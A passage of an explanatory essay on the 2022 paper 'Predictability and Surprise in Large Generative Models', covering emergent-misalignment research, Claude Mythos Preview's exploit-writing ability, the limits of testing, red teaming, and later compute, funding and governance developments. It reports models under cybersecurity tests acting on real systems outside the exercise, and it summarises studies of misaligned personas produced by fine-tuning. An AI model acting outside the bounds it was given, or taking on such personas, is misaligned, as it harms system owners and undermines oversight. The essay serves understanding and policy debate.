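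By 2026 researchers could partly explain emergent misalignment and predict some of it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) located a component that was present before fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an untouched model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features to ordinary web pages, where stories about villains and domination recurred. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal response to the test questions before fine-tuning to predict its detailed alignment scores afterward.

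That last result comes closest to a forecast, but it still requires test questions, and these are hard to choose. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* when they reviewed how others had measured the effect. Most studies used no more than about fifty questions, and some used fewer than ten. Using 3,202 test items that covered eight kinds of bad behaviour, from flattery to help with weapons of mass destruction, they showed that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in quite different ways. They consider it an open question why narrow training has such broad effects.

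### An ability Anthropic had not trained for

In April 2026 Anthropic came close to the situation Amodei had worried about, although it knew what its model could do. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that the company had not explicitly trained the new model to break into software. They attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and pointed out that the same improvements that make a model better at repairing security flaws also make it better at exploiting them.

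Given a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In a separate test on about a thousand open-source projects, it took complete control of a program's execution on ten fully patched targets, which Opus 4.6 had never done. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. A month earlier, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

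A company is not a neutral judge of its own product's power. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked the claim against about fifteen public and private tests, which mostly measure exploit development. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear, because companies using the model reported many more flaws but were also spending far more on the search. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

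So the surprise was how good Mythos Preview was at hacking and how soon that ability arrived. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, had been tracking hacking ability since 2023 with progressively harder tests, and it described Mythos Preview as a step up in an area that was already improving quickly. Anthropic found the ability before general release and at first gave the model only to selected partners and open-source developers. OpenAI, by contrast, learned from a stranger's tweet that GPT-3 could make websites.

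### Whether wider testing solves the problem

The Mythos case is the best argument that testing can reduce this kind of uncertainty. Once people have identified a danger, they can build tests for it, make them harder as models improve, and detect the danger before the public does. But testers struggled to keep up even in this case. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on Anthropic's existing tests, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether it could find unknown flaws in real software. Two months later, Epoch AI could find no public test of this skill that was still hard enough to distinguish between the best models.

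Testing helps much less with rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a tester who tries 3,200 random prompts has about a 73% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The tester would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of catching the problem at least once, while a service handling a million prompts a day would run into it about a hundred times daily. Testers do better than this in practice because they look where they expect problems, but Betley's team found misbehaviour in answers to questions about boredom after the napalm request had turned up nothing. Internal signals may help. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona sometimes showed up inside the model before its answers revealed a problem, though researchers had to find that pattern by studying models already known to misbehave.

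A test also covers only the version of the model that was tested. Sara Hooker, who leads a research lab at the AI company Cohere, told Quanta Magazine that if people can keep training a model after its release, nothing stops them from undoing much of its alignment. Each fine-tuned copy is in effect a new model, and its owner may test it only on the task they need it for.

Testing can itself cause harm. In 2026, several developers disclosed that models undergoing cybersecurity tests had acted on real computer systems outside the exercise. The testers knew which ability they were measuring but had not foreseen where the models would use it.

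## Why developers deploy anyway, and what became of the policy proposals

Ganguli and colleagues expected a developer to deploy a large model even though it can't list the model's behaviours in advance. Their reasons start from what the developer knows when it decides whether to pay for a bigger model.

Most research requires an open-ended investment with an uncertain result. With a scaling law, a company can calculate roughly how much it will cost to train a model to a given loss. If one of its products improves smoothly as loss falls, it can estimate the return too. A search company, for example, doesn't need to know which queries a new model will answer better, because its revenue depends on average performance across all of them. So the surprises that worry safety researchers barely affect an investor's estimate.

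Developers can also use scaling laws to see when spending isn't worthwhile, as with film ratings, and to save money in daily work. A team can check whether a new design still helps once models get large, and stop refining it if it doesn't. If a bigger model does no better than a smaller one, the team knows to look for a bug.

Two other motives don't depend on forecasting revenue. Scientists want large models for research in fields such as healthcare, education and law, and to test new algorithms. A record-breaking model also brings prestige, which can help its maker recruit scarce researchers or sell unrelated services, and can be a source of national pride. Unpredictability can also appeal to customers. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites the Anthropic paper for the point that people use AI partly to get original output they could not have foreseen.

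Developers face several obstacles. GPT-3 cost an estimated several million dollars to train, whereas about a decade earlier a graduate student trained AlexNet, a leading image-recognition model, on one desktop computer for a few thousand dollars. Large models also need engineers with unusual skills. Some safety problems, such as invented facts, had no robust solution in 2022, and others are discovered only after release. There were also no standards for safe deployment, and Ganguli and colleagues compared the situation to "building the plane as it is taking off".

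A shortage of money or engineers stops a developer outright, but safety problems and missing standards deter only a developer that expects to pay for the consequences. The team's argument therefore depends on the mostly unstated premise that the developer collects the revenue while much of the harm falls on other people. The law may not correct this. As *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out, liability depends on a foreseeable risk, and unpredictable systems make it harder to prove what caused the damage.

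Ganguli and colleagues concluded that the next few years would bring more developers, larger models and strong motives to release them despite possible harm.

### The evidence in 2022

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. About a year later, similar models began to appear in quick succession, and by January 2022 there were nine, with 137 to 530 billion parameters. Three came from China (Huawei, Inspur and Baidu), one from South Korea and one from Israel. Google, DeepMind and a partnership of Microsoft and Nvidia built the rest. The count covers only "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token, so it leaves out some large systems.

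Universities' share of the largest AI experiments had fallen sharply as the compute behind them grew more than 300,000-fold in a decade, or about 3.5 times a year. The largest language model anyone could download for free had 20 billion parameters.

Ganguli and colleagues warned that sampling bias might distort these data. They sorted projects mainly by the first author's employer and counted anyone with both a university and a company post as industry, which lowers the academic share. But they had no figures for the models that companies run inside search engines, recommendation systems and self-driving cars, and leaving those out raises the academic share.

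"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" also argued that harm had not stopped developers from deploying models. Microsoft had released its chatbot Tay without proper scrutiny, and Tay produced hateful language. Other researchers had shown that language models can memorise private information from their training data and help with disinformation campaigns.

### How the forecast turned out

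The models did get much larger. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates used at least 10^25 operations in training, about thirty times as many as GPT-3. Twelve developers in the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia made them, and most were released by mid-2025. The largest estimate, for xAI's Grok 3, is nearly 1,500 times GPT-3's compute. Many of these estimates are rough because developers publish so little.

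Growth has also been faster than in the decade before the paper. According to Epoch AI (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that five technology companies may spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

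The prediction that more organisations would build such models has been less accurate lately. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, counts 95 notable models in 2025, slightly fewer than the year before. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba made 42 of them. The dataset is hand-picked and incomplete, but it suggests that the entry costs described in the 2022 paper now keep many developers from building frontier models.

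The gap between industry and universities has widened. Companies produced 87 of the 95 models, and universities produced one. Outsiders also know less about the models than they did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts for several of today's largest systems, so nobody could redraw the 2022 timeline for them.

None of this proves that predictable returns drove the investment. ChatGPT's success after November 2022 showed companies that there were customers to win, and they may also have invested for fear of losing those customers to rivals, a motive that Ganguli and colleagues did not list separately. Investors do not treat the returns as predictable. Fears about the $828 billion helped cut $1 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies. Companies can use scaling laws to predict a model's loss, but they still have to guess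 what people will pay for.

### Computing power for universities

Ganguli and colleagues made five policy proposals. One was for governments to give academics free or heavily subsidised computing, so that people with less interest in profit could examine large models. They accepted that giving more people access to powerful computing might add to the risks, but thought academics had little reason to deploy models commercially.

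"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" also presented building a large model as affordable. A model like GPT-3 cost between $1 million and $10 million, while the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, had cost $5 billion. That comparison soon became outdated. If costs rise 3.5-fold a year, a model that cost $10 million in 2022 would cost $1.5 billion in 2026.

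The American government began planning a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in 2021, before the paper appeared. Ganguli and colleagues cited it as an example and acknowledged an objection to it in a footnote. In AI Now Institute's *Democratize AI?* (2021), the institute and Data & Society, another research group, argued that the government could build the resource soon only by licensing infrastructure from the big technology companies, which would strengthen the hold on AI that the programme was meant to loosen.

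The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024. Its partners included Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) reported that AI Now's co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, was still sceptical that spring. The pilot continued after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, according to FedScoop, and has supported over 800 research projects, by NSF's count.

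The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but the foundation is now making the programme permanent. In September it awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it (Bruch, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, 2026). The money pays for coordination, a website, training and support. A bill to write the resource into law had passed the House science committee by June (House Science Committee, *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act*, 2026).

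AI Now was right that the resource would rely on big technology companies, although federal and academic centres also supply computing. It is harder to say whether the resource has strengthened those companies. It has given hundreds of teams access they might not have had, as the 2022 paper recommended, but it has not put universities back at the frontier.

### Red teaming

Ganguli and colleagues asked developers to have people attack their models in long conversations, a practice called red teaming, to publish the methods, and to plan how they would fix any problems this revealed. They also suggested prizes for outsiders who found repeatable ways to break a system, and a commercial market in red teaming.

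Anthropic acted on this itself in August 2022, when Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, along with 38,961 attacks people had made on the company's models. They tested plain language models and three types with different safety measures, each at three sizes up to 52B parameters. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types, including plain language models, showed no clear trend with size. This complicates the team's finding six months earlier that larger models gave ruder replies.

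Outside testing followed in August 2023, when more than 2,000 people attacked models from eight developers, including Anthropic, at a White House-supported event at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas. Outside testing has since become routine at the leading companies, but the 2026 incidents in which models under test attacked real systems show that it needs its own safeguards.

### Boards, pledges and auditors

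Ganguli and colleagues wanted people other than investors to have a say in what companies deploy. For example, an oversight body might publicly criticise a company, or a company might elect board members to represent civil society or academia. The researchers also wanted developers to agree on voluntary good practice, which governments could later turn into standards and laws.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in September 2023, is close to the second idea. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent, which is a weakness in the design. The trust also applies to only one company, whose leaders include several of the paper's authors.

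On 29 September 2026 leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check. "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" called for outside auditing in 2022, but there is no sign that it shaped the accord.

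### Measuring what models can do

Ganguli and colleagues asked funders and companies to pay for better evaluation tools, especially ones that search across many prompts for abilities nobody has listed. They also wanted governments to monitor the abilities of deployed systems and support independent auditing. Jack Clark, one of the team, and Jess Whittlestone had already argued for government monitoring in 2021.

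Governments have done more on this proposal than on most of the others. In 2023, Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute, and the United States soon created a counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the American centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

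AI companies have also begun giving independent evaluators internal access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR access similar to its employees'. The company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Evaluators with this access can see a model before the public does, which outside auditors could rarely do in 2022, but they depend on the company's continued cooperation.

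Finally, the team asked for a systematic study of abrupt jumps, which in their experience affected a minority of tasks but were not especially rare. The research described earlier is a start on such a study.

### From the paper to policy

In September 2022 Anthropic issued a short memo for policymakers summarising "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models". The memo keeps the paper's central contrast and colours the timeline of models by country, which makes the international race easier to see. It cuts the five proposals to one line each and drops the suggestions for carrying them out. It repeats the finding about universities but omits the warning about sampling bias.

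The argument soon appeared in proposals for regulation. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues named three problems with the most capable models: dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and abilities spread quickly to others. The first is the 2022 paper's concern about abrupt and undiscovered abilities. Ganguli's group had mostly suggested experiments with governance, but Anderljung's group argued that self-regulation would not be enough and proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and possibly licences.

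A regulator then has to decide which models to cover before anyone knows what they can do. The European Union's AI Act uses compute, presuming that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The threshold relies on the 2022 paper's claim that general ability rises predictably with scale. Epoch AI also cites the link between compute and general ability in explaining why such thresholds have spread. Testing is still needed because, as the paper argued, a model's specific abilities are hard to predict.

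Sara Hooker, who had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*, criticized compute thresholds a year later in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training let small models outperform larger ones, she wrote, and a model can improve without new training by using more compute when it answers. GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA began to do arithmetic at very different sizes, which supports her argument, and a compute threshold likewise cannot identify which model will be good at designing a weapon.

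Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler answer in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute should serve only as a first filter. It is easy to measure, and developers can estimate it before training begins, when the model's abilities cannot yet be tested. This defence is reasonable as long as regulators can also act on dangerous models below the threshold, and the AI Act lets the European Commission designate such models as posing systemic risk.

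Outsiders have difficulty checking the figure, though. When a developer does not disclose its compute, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from the model's test scores. In trials on models whose compute was known, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and one was 4.6 times too high. GPT-4's estimated compute is only about twice the European threshold. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were probably below the threshold but could not rule out that they were above it.

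### A participant's account of the race

Ganguli and colleagues called the spread of ever-larger models "the current situation we must start from". They worked for Anthropic, which was building such models and intended to continue. Readers may fairly suspect a conflict of interest, since a developer benefits if policymakers treat the race as inevitable and ask only how to make it safer. None of the five proposals would directly limit the size of a model or stop anyone from training one.

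One reply is that the description was accurate regardless of who gave it. All ten models on the timeline came from other organisations, and Anthropic did not release its assistant Claude to the public until 2023. Its staff also argued that there was a scientific reason to build large models, because many of the most surprising abilities appear only at large scale and would be harder to study for researchers limited to small models. Anthropic has since added that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier.

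The reply is convincing for 2022, when one company's abstention would hardly have stopped the other nine developers. It is less convincing as a reason to sell the models, because a laboratory can study a dangerous ability without offering it to customers, unless it needs the revenue to pay for the next model. The reply also becomes less convincing as the company grows. By Stanford HAI's count, Anthropic released seven notable models in 2025, more than any developer except OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, so its own models are now part of the trend its researchers forecast. Ganguli's group did not say under what conditions Anthropic would hold a model back.
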